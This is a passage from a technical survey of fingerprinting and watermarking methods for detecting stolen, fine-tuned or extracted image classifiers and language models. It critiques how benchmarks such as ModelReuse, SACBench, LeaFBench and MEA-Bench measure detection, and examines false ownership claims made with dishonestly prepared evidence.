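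The tests described so far assume that the owner prepares the probes honestly. A second check is needed because an owner who wants to harm a competitor could choose probes that make innocent models look like copies.

### The parts of a fingerprint

Godinot and colleagues divide every fingerprint into queries, a representation and a detection step. The queries are the inputs that the owner sends to their own model and the suspect model. The representation of each model is either its answers or the similarities between them. In the detection step, the owner compares the two representations using a distance or a trained classifier, and uses unrelated models to set a threshold.

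They rebuilt four published detectors from these parts.

| Detector | Queries | What the owner compares |
|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Images altered to lie near a decision boundary | The labels |
| ModelDiff | Ordinary images, each paired with an altered version | How far the answer moves within each pair |
| SAC | Images that the protected model gets wrong | How similar the answers to any two images are |
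| ZestOfLIME | Many partly hidden versions of a few images | Which parts of an image affect the answer |

SAC, short for sample correlation, comes from Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?* For n images, the owner measures the similarity Cᵢⱼ between a model's answers to images i and j, and then calculates

distance = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | Cᵢⱼ(suspect) − Cᵢⱼ(protected) |

If the protected model gives nearly the same output for an image of a blurred cat and an image of a small dog, a copy probably will too. The comparison works even if the thief has changed the set of labels, because it never matches one model's labels with the other's.

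By recombining the parts of the four detectors, Godinot and colleagues made about a hundred new ones. Many were worse than the originals. The choice of queries mattered most. IPGuard normally starts from ordinary images and alters them, and starting from images that the protected model already gets wrong raised its detection rate by about ten points. The representation made little difference, according to Godinot and colleagues' conference poster. (These gains need confirming on models that played no part in picking the best combinations.)

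### A baseline that looks only at mistakes

The baseline is the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Good classifiers give the same correct answers, so the owner ignores those. The owner picks an input that the protected model gets wrong, sends it to the suspect, and answers "stolen" if the suspect gives the same wrong answer. Over many inputs, the share of repeated mistakes is a score.

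The method comes with a small guarantee. An exact copy repeats every mistake, so the baseline never misses one. For any other suspect, let δ be the share of all inputs on which the two models disagree, and let e and e′ be the error rates of the protected model and the suspect. The chance that one query clears the suspect is

δ_C ≥ (δ − e′) / e

The proof splits the disagreements by whether the protected model is right. Where it is right, the suspect must be wrong, so these disagreements make up at most a share e′ of all inputs. The remaining disagreements, at least δ − e′, fall on the protected model's mistakes, which make up a share e. Dividing δ − e′ by e gives the bound.

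Suppose the protected model is right 90% of the time, the suspect is right 95% of the time, and they disagree on 10% of inputs. A randomly chosen input clears the suspect 10% of the time. An input that the protected model gets wrong clears it at least half the time, since (0.10 − 0.05)/0.10 = 0.5. If the suspect's error rate is as large as δ, this bound falls to zero.

A majority vote over repeated queries can reduce the false positive rate, but only for suspects that differ from the protected model on more than half of its mistakes. Godinot and colleagues say that the vote lowers the false negative rate instead, but that rate is already zero for an exact copy.

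The guarantee, like the formal definition of a detector, includes extracted models among the models to clear. The pretrained copy in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiment repeated only 21% of the protected model's mistakes, so a single query would clear it 79% of the time. We therefore need experiments to measure how well the baseline detects extraction.

### Results at 100 queries

Godinot and colleagues ran the detectors on two existing collections of models, ModelReuse and SACBench. Each detector could send 100 queries, and its threshold allowed a false positive rate of 5%. The table gives the share of copies each detector caught. "Random images" means comparing answers on ordinary images chosen at random.

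| Detector | Fine-tuned | Pruned | Extracted from probabilities | Extracted from labels | Extracted from labels, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 100% | 94% | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| ModelDiff | 100% | 94% | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| ZestOfLIME | 100% | 86% | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| SAC | 100% | 92% | 81% | 59% | 100% |
| AKH baseline | 100% | 91% | 78% | 46% | 92% |
| Random images | 100% | 71% | 46% | 7% | 6% |

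All six also detected every unmodified copy, and all except the random images detected every quantized copy. Even comparing answers on random images is enough to detect most stolen weights, so a paper that reports 100% detection of fine-tuned copies has shown very little about its detector.

Extracted copies are much harder to detect. Random scores would catch 5% of the copies at this threshold, so IPGuard's 12% on copies extracted from labels is not far from guessing. SAC beats the baseline on every kind of extraction by a modest 3 to 13 points, and both SAC and the baseline rely on the protected model's mistakes. The figures come from five runs on models that other researchers had already trained, so the small standard deviations Godinot and colleagues report (mostly below 0.05) do not show how much the results would vary with new models.

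The baseline caught 92% of the adversarially trained copies but only 46% of the ordinary copies extracted from labels, even though adversarial training should help a thief escape detection. This is probably because the adversarially trained copies all come from SACBench, which is easier, while the ordinary ones come from both collections. A difference between two columns of such a table can therefore reflect a difference between the collections.

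Most detectors stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and SAC and ModelDiff got worse between 100 and 400. Godinot and colleagues suspect that with more images, the similarities between answers grow for copies and independent models alike, which narrows the gap between them. ZestOfLIME needs between 1,000 and 128,000 queries to perform as its inventors reported, so its results here understate what it can do for an owner who can send that many.

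### How one overall figure hides a failure

In *ModelDiff*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built ModelReuse, a collection of 114 image classifiers, to test their ModelDiff detector. They took two networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them to recognise flowers or dog breeds, then pruned, quantized, distilled or extracted the fine-tuned models. They also trained 28 models from scratch for comparison.

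From these models they formed 144 pairs in which one model derives from the other. They counted a pair as detected if its similarity was higher than that of all 71 comparison pairs, each of which contained an unrelated model. ModelDiff detected 132 of the 144 pairs, or 91.7%. The twelve it missed were the twelve extracted models, so it detected 0% of them.

Li and colleagues reported this and called extraction a remaining challenge, but a reader who saw only the overall figure would expect the detector to catch nine in ten extracted models. The label "distilled" could also mislead. ModelDiff caught all twelve distilled models in the direct comparison, but those had learned from the protected model's internal features, which a copier with only API access can't see.

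In Godinot and colleagues' results, IPGuard caught 72% of the copies on average across eight kinds of theft, but only 12% of those extracted from labels. An owner worried about that kind of theft would need the second figure. The overall figure depends on how many easy kinds of theft the experimenters included, so a test should report each kind separately.

### Distances between models

Godinot and colleagues also looked for a way to tell whether a collection is easy without relying on a particular fingerprint. For each pair of models, they measured δ_C, the share of the protected model's mistakes on which the suspect gives a different answer. δ_C is 0 for an exact copy. If copies cluster at low values and independent models at high ones, almost any detector based on mistakes will separate them.

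In SACBench the two groups were well separated, and the distances within the collection varied little. In ModelReuse the distances varied much more, and the groups overlapped considerably. Godinot and colleagues conclude that SACBench has too little variety and happens to suit SAC, the detector it was built to test.

The way Guan and colleagues made their models supports this. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves, one for the owner and one for the thief, and trained five models for each of four designs and each kind of attack. Those five models were similar because they differed only in their random seeds. The copies extracted from labels were also accurate, averaging between 81% and 86% depending on the design, compared with 87% for the protected model. Li and colleagues note that their extracted models were less accurate than the other copies, so part of the difference between the collections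 may be due to the quality of the copies. On their own models, Guan and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.00 for SAC on copies extracted from labels, compared with 0.81 for IPGuard.

Experimenters can measure δ_C before they run a detector, using only a few hundred queries per model. If the collection is too easy, it's better to add harder recipes for copies and closer independent models than to throw out every pair that the baseline gets right. Throwing out those pairs would make the baseline fail by construction, and any other detector would look better by comparison.

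Harder negatives are more difficult to produce than extra positives. Anyone can make more copies of a known model, but there is no list of the ways an honest developer might arrive at a similar one. Godinot and colleagues, in their poster, call the true positive rate easy to estimate and the false positive rate "intractable".

### When the accuser cheats

False positives are normally accidental, but *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies an accuser who produces them on purpose.

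In one procedure for resolving disputes over stolen models, the accuser registers a model and some evidence with a trusted timestamp before any dispute begins. The evidence is a set of inputs with the answers that copies of the model should give. Later, the judge sends the inputs to the suspect's model and counts the matches. If the share of matches is above a threshold and the accuser registered first, the judge rules that the suspect's model is stolen.

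The timestamp stops the accuser from tailoring the evidence to a model that already exists, but the accuser can still register inputs that nearly all models for the same task get wrong in the same way. Models trained on similar data share weaknesses, so a slight alteration to an input that fools one model often fools others. An honest owner of a fingerprint looks for alterations that fool only the protected model and its copies, while a dishonest one also accepts alterations that fool independent models.

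Liu and colleagues surveyed sixteen watermarks and fingerprints, found that all of them fit this outline, and attacked six. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10, where the innocent suspect had a different design and different training images from the accuser's model. The figures are percentages of matching answers, except those for dataset inference, which use their own scale.

| Scheme | Highest innocent score, honest evidence | Lowest copy's score, honest evidence | Threshold halfway between | Innocent model's score, dishonest evidence |
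|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi (wrong labels for unusual images) | 10.0 | 48.0 | 29.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE (wrong label for marked images) | 1.8 | 64.0 | 32.9 | 69.3 |
| Li (wrong labels for images with a hidden mark) | 23.0 | 100 | 61.5 | 94.3 |
| DAWN (wrong answers to a few customer queries) | 1.0 | 76.0 | 38.5 | 69.3 |
| Lukas (altered images that fool only copies) | 28.0 | 87.0 | 57.5 | 94.3 |
| Dataset inference | 90.0 | 72.8 | 81.4 | 100 |

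With honest evidence, the first five schemes separate copies from innocent models perfectly, so each would have an average precision of 1. With dishonest evidence, an innocent model passes the halfway threshold for every scheme, and for the Lukas fingerprint it scores higher than the weakest genuine copy. A perfect ranking therefore doesn't show that a scheme can withstand a dishonest accuser, because the ranking test used only honest evidence.

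Liu and colleagues write that false claims scored above even the strictest threshold, which was the lowest score of any copy, for every scheme except Li's. In this setting DAWN is also an exception, because its false claim scored 69.3, below the threshold of 76.0. The strict threshold was unusually high because they made their "extracted" models by fine-tuning the protected model on its own labels. Copies trained from scratch would probably match less often, so a judge who wanted to catch them would have to lower the threshold, which would make false claims easier.

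Dataset inference fails even when the accuser is honest, because it gives at least one innocent model a higher score than one of the copies. This is consistent with the false alarms that Szyller and colleagues found with the method.

The results for the six schemes are also not independent. Adi, Li and Lukas have identical scores because the same set of altered images served as false evidence against all three, and EWE and DAWN share another set. The percentages are shares of matching answers, so 94.3 does not mean that 94.3% of innocent developers would be accused. Each setting had one kind of innocent suspect, and results were averaged over five runs. But the false claims also passed the halfway threshold in every other setting, including ten-category ImageNet models.

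The attack doesn't require an accurate model. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model was 75% accurate could pass the halfway threshold of all six schemes against a suspect model that was 86% accurate. Preparing the evidence took less than twenty minutes, not counting the time to train a few helper models.

Liu and colleagues also tested a commercial target, Amazon's Rekognition service, knowing nothing about its design or training data. They trained a model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, and falsely claimed that Rekognition was stolen from it. The service matched the false evidence on 68% of the images, and the claims passed the strictest threshold for all six schemes. This means little for EWE and Li's scheme, whose watermarks didn't distinguish a copy from an innocent model on this task even with honest evidence. EWE gave the innocent model 3.7% and the copy 2.0%, and Li's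 scheme gave 55% and 56%. The result for dataset inference is more convincing, since the service scored 0 with honest evidence and 99.9 with dishonest evidence.

### What a judge could do

Liu and colleagues consider several remedies, all of them costly or partial.

The judge could demand a cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the procedure. For a watermark, such a proof doesn't cover how the accuser picked the images. For a fingerprint, it would also have to cover the training of the protected model, which, according to the paper, would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

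A more practical remedy is for the judge to train several independent models and reject any evidence that flags any of them. In a talk also titled *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, Szyller, a co-author, called this effective for all the schemes and said the judge can reuse the models in later disputes. A few models are enough to expose crude evidence. If the evidence flags 90% of innocent models, the chance that it flags none of the judge's three models is one in a thousand. Evidence that flags only 10% would flag none of ten models 35% of the time, so a careful accuser could still sometimes succeed. The accuser might also probe the judge's models and design evidence that doesn't flag them, which is why Liu and colleagues want the judge to limit the number of claims or charge for them.

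The remedy depends on the timestamp, because an accuser who can prepare evidence after the suspect's model is public can tailor it to implicate that model and no other, not even the judge's. As far as Liu and colleagues knew, nobody had timestamped any existing model.

The judge could also produce the evidence. For most fingerprints, the judge can wait until there is a dispute, but for a watermark, the judge would have to take part before every release. Having the judge produce the evidence is impossible for DAWN, whose evidence comes from customers' queries, and useless for dataset inference, because the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.

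Finally, developers could protect themselves by training their models to resist altered images. In one experiment, this cut the match with false evidence from 94.3% to 32.5%, while the model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. Liu and colleagues call the defence effective but say it has drawbacks. However, 32.5% is still above the halfway threshold of 29% for the Adi watermark. Training also takes 3 to 30 times longer, and innocent developers would have to accept these drawbacks to guard against other people's dishonesty.

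A watermark with a random key has a related weakness. An accuser could try a million keys on a few independent models and register the key those models match best. That key was not drawn at random, so the p-value is invalid even if the timestamp is valid. Having the judge draw the key would solve this.

### FIT-Print's fixed target

Detectors such as ModelDiff and SAC compare patterns in the answers and don't need the suspect model to make a mistake, so Liu and colleagues' altered images are not the obvious way to attack them. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead used images altered to be so easy that every competent model gives the same confident answer, which makes two independent models look alike.

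| Detector and task | Innocent model's distance, honest evidence | Innocent model's distance, dishonest evidence | Average distance of real copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| ZestOfLIME, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| ZestOfLIME, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

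Shao and colleagues conclude that all three detectors are vulnerable. The evidence for this is strong for ModelDiff, where the innocent model ends up closer than the average copy. For ZestOfLIME, the innocent model is still 20% and 36% further away than the average copy. SAC's distances hardly change, and on the dog data it cannot tell the groups apart even with honest evidence.

They attribute this to these detectors accepting any resemblance, which leaves an accuser a lot of freedom. FIT-Print therefore fixes in advance the pattern that a model's answers must produce. The owner registers a pattern of 256 bits, such as a logo of 16 by 16 pixels, and alters a set of images until the protected model's answers produce that pattern. In one version, each bit records whether a model's answer to an altered image stays close to its answer to the original. Copies should reproduce most of the pattern,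 and the owner makes this more likely by also tuning the images on some modified copies.

The detector flags a suspect if the share of wrong bits is below a threshold τ. If an innocent model got each of the k bits right half of the time, independently, the chance of a false alarm would be

Σ C(k, d) / 2ᵏ, summed over d from 0 to τk

Shao and colleagues require this to be at most one in a billion. Under that limit, up to 80 of 256 bits can be wrong, or a threshold of 0.316.

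They tested it on flower and dog classifiers, each built with two designs, which made four protected models. Each protected model had twelve copies, two of them extracted. For each protected model, the 36 copies of the other three served as independent models, which gives 144 cases across all four.

| Detector | Extracted models caught (of 8) | Independent cases flagged (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 50% | 30.6% |
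| MetaV | 87.5% | 4.8% |
| ModelDiff | 50% | 4.0% |
| ZestOfLIME | 25% | 7.6% |
| SAC | 100% | 39.6% |
| FIT-Print, both versions | 100% | 0% |

FIT-Print also caught all forty copies made in other ways. These are the best results in the comparison, but the test is small. Catching eight extracted models out of eight is consistent with a true rate of 69%. The 144 independent cases come from only four families of models, which form twelve combinations of protected model and suspect family. In eight of those combinations, the suspects are easy negatives because they descend from a classifier of the other kind of picture.

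The one-in-a-billion figure also depends on an innocent model's bits being like coin tosses, each equally likely to be right or wrong. When the detector had the suspect's full output, innocent models got roughly half of the bits wrong on average. When it had only the top label, they got 37% or 40% wrong, depending on the version. A model that gets each bit wrong with a probability of 37% would fall below the threshold about 3.5% of the time. Shao and colleagues observed no false alarms in that setting, but the formula can't explain that result.

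To test resistance to cheating, the designers played a dishonest accuser who tunes the images on independent models so that those models produce the pattern too. The innocent suspects' error rates hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. This is encouraging and agrees with earlier findings that forcing many models to give one particular wrong answer is harder than making them wrong in any way. But designers are rarely the toughest attackers of their own defence, and these designers admit they have no formal proof.

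In their attack, the accuser tuned the images but kept the logo, though it could also have changed the logo. Shao and colleagues show that random noise works as well as a logo, so a dishonest accuser could find the bits that several independent models already share and register those as the pattern. This would not work if the judge assigned the pattern.

The same problem occurs with language models. *SELF* (2025) attacked HuRef, a fingerprint that depends partly on the input text. A 100-round search for a suitable input raised the similarity between two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B, from 28% to 95%. The search used both models, so requiring the accuser to register the input before the suspect's model exists would block this version of the attack.

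### Adding both checks to a test

Neither check needs many new models. An experimenter who already has separate groups of independent models for calibration and for the final test can proceed like this:

1. Measure δ_C for every pair and show its distribution for each kind of theft and each kind of independent model.
2. Run the baseline with the same number of queries as the detector, choose its threshold in the same way, and print the two results side by side for each kind of theft.
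3. Ask someone who did not design the detector to prepare dishonest evidence. This person may use the calibration models but must not see the final group.
4. Score the final group with the dishonest evidence, keeping the threshold as it was, and report this false positive rate beside the honest one.

The third step has to follow the rules a real accuser would face. If the scheme requires registration before the suspect's model exists, the dishonest accuser may not query the final group. If a judge would draw the key or the pattern, the experimenter should draw it in the test.

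Suppose a detector flags none of 53 independent models when the owner prepares the evidence honestly, but 50 of them when the owner prepares it dishonestly. The owner could still use the detector privately to decide which competitors to investigate, since owners gain nothing by deceiving themselves. But a court should not accept its verdict unless somebody other than the owner prepared the probes.

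## Tests on large language models

Most of the experiments described so far used models small enough for researchers to train dozens of them. Training a large language model begins with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Few research groups can afford to pretrain even one model with billions of parameters, let alone thirty with different seeds, so most tests of detectors for these models use public models. Developers share models on sites such as Hugging Face and usually state which existing model they started from. Researchers treat models with a common ancestor as related and all others as independent.

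### LeaFBench

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a collection of this kind called LeaFBench. It starts from seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, TinyLlama and two sizes of Qwen2.5. For each, they collected models that other developers had made from it by instruction tuning (training it to follow requests), ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning of a few added weights, quantization, merging with other models, or distillation. They also ran the instruction-tuned models under changed settings, such as different system prompts (one tells the model to answer as Elon Musk), different levels of randomness in sampling, and access to retrieved documents. In all, LeaFBench covers thirteen kinds of modification.

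The collection has 149 members, but only 65 are separate sets of weights. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models, each under twelve settings. Thirteen of the models serve as protected models, and comparing each with all 149 gives 1,937 pairs.

| Detector | What it examines | AUC | Caught at 1% FPR | AUC on distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% | 1.000 |
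| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% | 1.000 |
| REEF | Internal activity | 0.896 | 63.4% | 0.843 |
| Gradient | How training would change the weights | 0.798 | 37.4% | 0.886 |
| TRAP | Answers | 0.712 | 22.7% | 0.567 |
| MET | Answers | 0.654 | 35.6% | 0.561 |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 25.3% | 0.515 |
| SEF | Answers | 0.581 | 28.2% | 0.516 |

Comparing weights worked almost perfectly. The four detectors that used only answers, which are all an owner gets when the suspect model is behind an API, did poorly. TRAP, which searches for a prompt that makes the protected model give one particular answer, had the highest AUC of the four. But MET, which tests whether two models' answers could come from the same distribution, caught more related models than TRAP at an FPR of 1%.

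Shao and colleagues also report accuracies of 82% to 89% for these four detectors, but a program that labelled every pair "not derived" would be about 86% accurate, because about 86% of the pairs are unrelated.

### Stemma, its rivals and the prompt format

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on the 56 public models mentioned earlier, which comprise seven families of eight. The pretrained and instruction-tuned models in each family served as protected models. Comparing each of these 14 with the other 55 models gives 770 pairs, of which 98 are related. Pairs from different Qwen families (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B) are hard negatives, because the three families have similar designs and training recipes but none descends from another.

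Stemma, which counts repeated wrong answers, selects its probes from 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions. It keeps questions where the protected model gives the same wrong answer when the options change places, prefers that answer by a clear margin, and an unrelated model seldom chooses it. The best forty become the probes. This selection made a descendant much easier to distinguish from an unrelated model. On forty random questions, an instruction-tuned descendant of Qwen2.5-7B repeated 32 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B repeated 21. On forty selected questions, they repeated 39 and 10. Phi-3.5-mini, the unrelated model used for selection, is not in the test collection, so the choice of probes did not leak information about the negatives.

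| Detector | AUC, pretrained protected models | AUC, instruction-tuned protected models | AUC, all | Caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 87.8% |
| LLMmap | 0.480 | 0.851 | 0.665 | 10.2% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.535 | 0.775 | 0.617 | 19.4% |
| Nikolić and colleagues' agreement test | 0.461 | 0.722 | 0.556 | 19.4% |
| LLMPrint | 0.428 | 0.615 | 0.516 | 7.1% |

Stemma caught 86 of the 98 related pairs at a threshold that allowed six false positives. It did better, with an AUC of 0.995, in a second test where the suspects ran under changed system prompts and sampling settings.

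For pretrained protected models, the rival methods performed close to chance, largely because of the prompt format. A pretrained model continues the text it receives. A chat model normally receives the same text inside a template that marks it as a user's message, sometimes with a default system prompt added. In the main test, the pretrained protected models got plain text while most suspects got the template. The agreement test compares the first token of each reply, so it was comparing replies to different inputs. When every model got plain text, the agreement test's overall AUC rose from 0.556 to the 0.988 reported earlier.

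LeaFBench's answer-only detectors also did worse when the protected model was pretrained rather than instruction-tuned. On Qwen2.5-7B, TRAP's AUC was 0.545 for the pretrained version and 0.839 for the instruction-tuned one. Shao and colleagues think pretrained models are harder to recognise because their replies vary more. That may be part of the reason, but the agreement test's recovery suggests that the format can matter more than the model. An owner should therefore check what text each model receives before concluding that two models are unrelated.

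The format does not explain every poor result. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, which searches for prompts that make the protected model give one word a slightly higher probability than another, then counts how many of these preferences a suspect shares. In its inventors' test on about 700 descendants of five models, LLMPrint identified between 81% and 98% of them from answers alone, with false positive rates of at most 1.5% and an AUC of at least 0.94. In Zhang and colleagues' retest, the AUC was only 0.615 for instruction-tuned protected models, even though the protected model and most of the suspects used chat templates. The two tests used different models, and researchers retesting a rival's method may set it up less carefully than its inventors would.

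### Descendants are not extracted models

In all of these tests, the positive cases contain the protected model's weights, usually with some changes. Shao and colleagues define a derived model as one that inherits a substantial part of the original's learned parameters. If someone queries an API and trains a different model on the answers, that model inherits none of those parameters, so HuRef and PDF would have nothing to detect.

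As labeled, the "distilled" models in these collections do not test for extraction. One of them, "mistral7b-distilled-from-deepseek-r1-qwen32b", appears in both LeaFBench and the Stemma collection. Its developer apparently trained Mistral 7B on answers from a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Both collections label it a descendant of Mistral because its weights came from Mistral. In a test for extraction, the protected model would be the DeepSeek model that supplied the answers, and Mistral would be only the starting point.

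HuRef's AUC of 1.000 on distilled models therefore means that it recognised the weights they started from. The result does not show whether HuRef could identify the model they learned from. The answer-only detectors had AUCs between 0.515 and 0.567 on the same group, so they could barely recognise even the starting model.

### Which public models are independent?

The same names cast doubt on the negatives. The Stemma collection has a Qwen3 model called "Regulus-Qwen3-R1-Llama-Distill-1.7B", a name that suggests it learned from the answers of a Llama descendant. It counts as unrelated to Llama, which is correct in a test of inherited weights but would be doubtful in a test of extraction.

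These developers include the teacher model's name in their own model's name. Others may train on another model's answers without saying so, which is what the accusations of 2026 are about. A developer may also collect such answers from the web unknowingly. Nobody can rule out such training for most public language models, so "independent" in these collections means only that the models share no known weights.

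Mislabeled negatives can make a good detector look bad. Suppose someone tested a detector of extraction on the 672 pairs that Stemma labels unrelated, and ten of them were cases of undisclosed copying. An FPR of 1% allows only six false positives, so a detector that correctly gave all ten a high score would exceed the limit. To meet it, the experimenter would have to raise the threshold and miss real copies.

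Release dates can rule out copying for only some pairs of models. An experimenter can use the original Llama 2, released in 2023, as a negative for Qwen2.5, released in 2024, but can't use Qwen2.5 as a negative for Llama 2 based on dates alone. Later fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 need their own check.

Even models that never exchanged answers can become alike through training. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, using the same seven model families as Stemma. They gave each model 200 inputs and compared the models' internal activity. The usual similarity measure was badly biased with so few inputs. For two sets of random numbers with 8,192 dimensions, it gave 0.976 on a scale where 1 means identical, while a corrected version gave 0.001.

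With the corrected measure, seven separately pretrained models still had an average similarity of 0.69. The same designs with random weights averaged 0.46, so training made the models more alike. The most similar pair was Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, at 0.80. In a related comparison, the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). This supports using Qwen models as hard negatives.

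REEF, which relies on this kind of similarity, treats scores of 0.5 or more as evidence of a shared origin. At that threshold it flagged all 672 unrelated pairs, although its AUC on LeaFBench was 0.896. Tang and colleagues' own detector, TrFP, is designed to detect inherited weights, as the others are. It measures how strongly each layer changes its input, and it made no errors on the 770 pairs at the same threshold.

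### A benchmark that trains extracted models

In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, published MEA-Bench, which makes the copies by extraction. For the tests of detectors, the protected model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters. The copier could send it 1,000 queries and saw only text. Each copy started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, and the copier fine-tuned a small set of added weights by one of three methods:

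- **SeqKD** trains on the answers to 1,000 questions from a fixed pool, mostly real users' requests.
- **SODA** starts from the SeqKD copy and trains it to prefer the protected model's answers to its own.
- **QEDKS** starts with three questions, generates 997 more from templates and as follow-ups to earlier answers, and trains on all the answers.

Liu and colleagues checked the quality of the copies by measuring their accuracy on six standard tasks and how similar their replies to 3,000 new prompts were to the protected model's. On the similarity scale, 1 means identical and random pairs of sentences score about 0. The SeqKD copy scored −0.02, the SODA copy 0.04 and the QEDKS copy 0.14. Their accuracies were 57.6%, 57.7% and 63.3%, respectively. The accuracy tables give no figures for the protected model or for Qwen2.5-7B before extraction, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the copies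 gained.

They probably gained little, at least with SeqKD. Its settings allow one pass over the answers, with at most 32 weight updates. QEDKS made two passes, with up to 126 updates and a learning rate ten times as high.

A separate experiment that trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to copy a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supports the same conclusion. After training on only 100 answers, in at most four updates, the SeqKD copy had a similarity of 0.343 and an accuracy of 60.7%. With 1,000 answers, its similarity was 0.337 and its accuracy 61.1%. Nearly all of the resemblance must have existed before the extraction began.

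The Llama experiment also included Model Leeching, which strips each reply down to the bare answer before training. With 1,000 queries, its copy was as accurate as SeqKD's, but its similarity to the protected model was only 0.073. A detector that compares wording would find little evidence that such a copy was extracted. The detector tests did not include Model Leeching.

### Watermarks that the copies did not inherit

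Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks on the Qwen copies: Xu and colleagues' Antidistillation Fingerprinting, GINSEW, and Radioactivity, which checks whether a model learned from text with the older kind of green-token watermark. For each extraction method, they trained one copy on ordinary ("clean") answers and another on watermarked answers to the same questions. Each cell in the table gives the clean copy's score first and the watermarked copy's second.

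| Watermark and score | SeqKD | SODA | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation Fingerprinting, p-value | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| GINSEW, P_snr | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ / 2.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰ / 7.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 6.3 × 10⁻²² / 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Radioactivity, p-value | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.03 / 0.18 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ / 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The copies showed no sign of the Antidistillation Fingerprinting watermark, which had identified 55% of copies in the most realistic setting tested in its original paper. These copies learned so little from the answers that they may not have learned the watermark either, so the result is better evidence about brief extraction than about the watermark in general.

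The GINSEW scores are hard to believe. In the original experiments, a threshold of 5 separated copies from independent models perfectly. A copy that had failed to learn the watermark should still score around 1, because P_snr is a ratio and noise has power at every frequency. Pure noise would produce a score near 10⁻²⁰ less than once in a billion billion tries. A fault in the calculation seems much more likely, such as recorded probabilities that never varied. Liu and colleagues write that GINSEW separated the QEDKS copies most clearly, but they base this on two scores that are both effectively zero. The retest therefore gives no reason to revise the earlier results.

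Radioactivity shows why the clean copies matter. The watermarked QEDKS copy had a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which would look like a clear detection if it were the only copy tested. The clean copy, which was never exposed to the watermark, had almost the same p-value. Something other than the watermark must have produced both results, perhaps repeated phrases that the test counted as separate evidence. With a p-value threshold of 0.05, the test would also have flagged the clean SODA copy and cleared the watermarked one.

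### Clean, watermarked and rewritten answers

A copier may suspect a watermark and rewrite the answers before training on them. To test whether this works, Liu and colleagues used the Llama pair to train SeqKD copies on clean answers, watermarked answers, and rewritten watermarked answers. One program paraphrased the answers, and another translated them into French and back.

First, the copy trained on watermarked answers must score clearly higher than the clean copy, which shows that it inherited the signal. Then the copy trained on rewritten answers must score lower than the copy trained on watermarked answers. If the watermarked answers did not raise the score, there was no signal to remove, and a low score after rewriting proves nothing. The table gives the results for Radioactivity.

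| Training answers | p-value | Accuracy | Similarity to the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 58.3% | 0.374 |
| Watermarked | 0.31 | 58.1% | 0.377 |
| Watermarked, then paraphrased | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.173 |
| Watermarked, then translated and back | 0.80 | 48.6% | 0.088 |

Liu and colleagues state the rule, but they conclude that both kinds of rewriting weakened Radioactivity. The p-values move in the expected direction, but a p-value of 0.31 or lower turns up about three times in ten without any watermark. The first step therefore failed, and the table can't show removal. They say the copies inherited no clear signal from the other two watermarks.

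The last two columns are needed because rewriting can also ruin the training material. Translation reduced the copy's accuracy by more than nine percentage points, and both methods removed more than half of its similarity to the protected model. A watermark is still somewhat useful if a copier can escape detection only by ending up with a much worse model. Paraphrasing would have been a successful attack if it had raised the copy's p-value from one in a million to 0.53 while reducing accuracy by two points. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with random synonyms was a better demonstration because GINSEW had ranked the copies perfectly before the attack, and the researchers also reported the loss in translation quality.

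### The DuFFin ranking

MEA-Bench also includes a small ranking test of DuFFin, a fingerprint based on multiple-choice questions. A suspect model's score is the share of 508 questions on which it chose the same option as the protected model.

| Rank | Model | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Control | 0.705 |
| 2 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Control | 0.547 |
| 3 | QEDKS copy | Extracted | 0.467 |
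| 4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Control | 0.360 |
| 5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Control | 0.278 |
| 6 | SODA copy | Extracted | 0.254 |
| 7 | SeqKD copy | Extracted | 0.252 |

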